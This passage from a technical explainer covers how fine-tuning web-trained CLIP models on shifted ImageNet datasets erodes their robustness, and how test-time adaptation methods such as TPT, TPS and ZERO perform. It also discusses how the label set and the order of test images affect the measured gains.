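| Average of four models | +3.9 | −16.0 | −17.9 |
| Training only the final layer | +0.7 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The model trained on LAION-2B, a web collection of two billion captioned images, started with the best average accuracy, about 60%, but fell to little more than 20% after plain fine-tuning. The model trained only on ImageNet started with much lower accuracy and finished above 40%. Averaging halved the drop in accuracy for the web-trained models, but they were still much less accurate than before fine-tuning.

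The "average of four" combines the original model, the plainly fine-tuned one, and two others trained with penalties for drifting too far from the original. Plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-R raised the ImageNet-only model's accuracy on the artificial drawings from 39.1% to 51.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 79.2% to 69.8%. The average of four reached 55.8% on the drawings and 78.9% on ImageNet.

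Some of the gains are inflated because three of the eight datasets consist of altered ImageNet validation photographs. A model fine-tuned on one of them has seen the photographs behind the other two, with their labels. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet-only model scored 92.2% on the artificial cartoons, up from 66.2%, while its accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. This leak can't explain why the web-trained models' accuracy collapsed, since it would raise their scores.

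The team ruled out fast overfitting as the cause of the collapse, because the web-trained models learned the new datasets more slowly than another model that kept its robustness. They also ruled out unusual styles, because fine-tuning on ordinary validation photographs did similar damage. The size of the fine-tuning set mattered a lot. When the team fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on only a few ImageNet photographs per class, its accuracy fell both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets.

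Models pretrained on more images also lost more accuracy. CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million images lost 3 to 7 points, while OpenAI's model with the same architecture lost 24. Nobody has explained why more pretraining makes a model more fragile. The main experiments used the same learning rate for every model, which may have been too high for CLIP. However, the team reports that the losses on small sets persisted when they varied the learning rate and the length of training.

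For a developer with a web-trained model and a few thousand labelled cartoons, training only the final layer is the safest of these options. It usually gains less accuracy on the cartoons themselves. (If the cartoons cover only some of the classes, the logits of the missing classes will also need correcting.)

### Adapting during the test

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a model while it classifies, using the test images but not their labels. Many versions rely on *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are:

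$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Confident predictions are more often right, so a method that lowers the entropy may also raise accuracy.

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), an early method for CLIP, handles each test image like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, for instance by cropping it at random.
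2. Classify every copy and keep only the most confident predictions.
3. Average their probabilities, and adjust a few numbers in the text prompt so that the entropy of the average falls.
4. Classify the image with the adjusted prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, a controlled study from 2026, ran more than 20 methods on the same CLIP model with the same code. Some of its results:

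| Method | What it does | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | No adaptation | 74.0% | 46.1% | 47.9% |
| TPT | Adjusts the prompt | 76.5% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| TPS | Shifts each class's text vector | 79.3% | 50.3% | 58.4% |
| ECALP | Compares the image with earlier test images | 77.7% | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| ZERO | Lets the confident copies vote | 76.7% | 47.7% | 56.1% |

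TPS was the best method on ImageNet-R, removing about a fifth of zero-shot CLIP's errors. Adaptation can also lower accuracy, as one variant of TPT did on ImageNet-R, to 71.7%.

ZERO matches TPT on ImageNet-R without any training, which suggests that most of TPT's gain comes from using many copies of the image and discarding the uncertain ones. The study's other experiments support this. Raising the number of training steps per image from 1 to 20 lifted TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. With a single step, using more copies added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS, and filtering out uncertain copies added another 3.0 and 7.8 points, respectively.

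The reset in step 4 is essential. Without it, TPT's accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Each confident wrong answer changes the prompt slightly and makes similar errors more likely on the next image.

No method was best on every kind of shift. On ImageNet-C, the best method adjusted CLIP's normalisation layers, which control the scale of the signals inside the network. It raised accuracy from 25.5% to 35.0%, compared with 27.4% for TPS. On the natural shifts, including renditions, it averaged less than one percentage point above zero-shot CLIP. These layers correct the low-level statistics that noise and blur change, but a cartoon differs from a photograph in other ways.

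### Adaptation and the label set

Entropy depends on which classes are on the list, so the label set can decide whether adaptation helps or hurts. Lowering the entropy by gradient descent changes the logit of class $j$ in proportion to

$$p_j\,(\ln p_j + H)$$

This is positive only if $p_j$ is greater than $e^{-H}$. Each step therefore raises the logits of classes with $p_j$ above that threshold and lowers the rest.

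The cartoon lighthouse from the background section shows the effect. With all five classes, "comic book" has a probability of 56.2% and "lighthouse" 34.1%. The entropy is 0.98, which puts the threshold at 37.6%. A step towards lower entropy raises "comic book" and lowers "lighthouse", so the model becomes more confident in its mistake. If the tester removes "comic book" first, "lighthouse" has 77.9% and the threshold is 51.4%, so the same step strengthens the correct answer. (TPT changes the prompt instead of the logits directly, but it pursues the same goal.)

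The tests on CLIP use a list of class names supplied by the tester. With only ImageNet-R's 200 names, distracting classes such as "comic book" are excluded before adaptation begins, so a gain measured that way may shrink or turn into a loss with all 1,000 ImageNet names. Running the adaptation once with each list would show whether this happens. Masking the saved logits afterwards isn't enough, because the list affects the adaptation itself.

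Some methods also exploit the order of the images. The 2026 study included streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together. When the classes were completely separated, MOON, a method designed for such streams, reached 71.0%, while most of the other methods gained nothing from the ordering. This is another reason to shuffle the test images, unless the real system will also receive them sorted by class.
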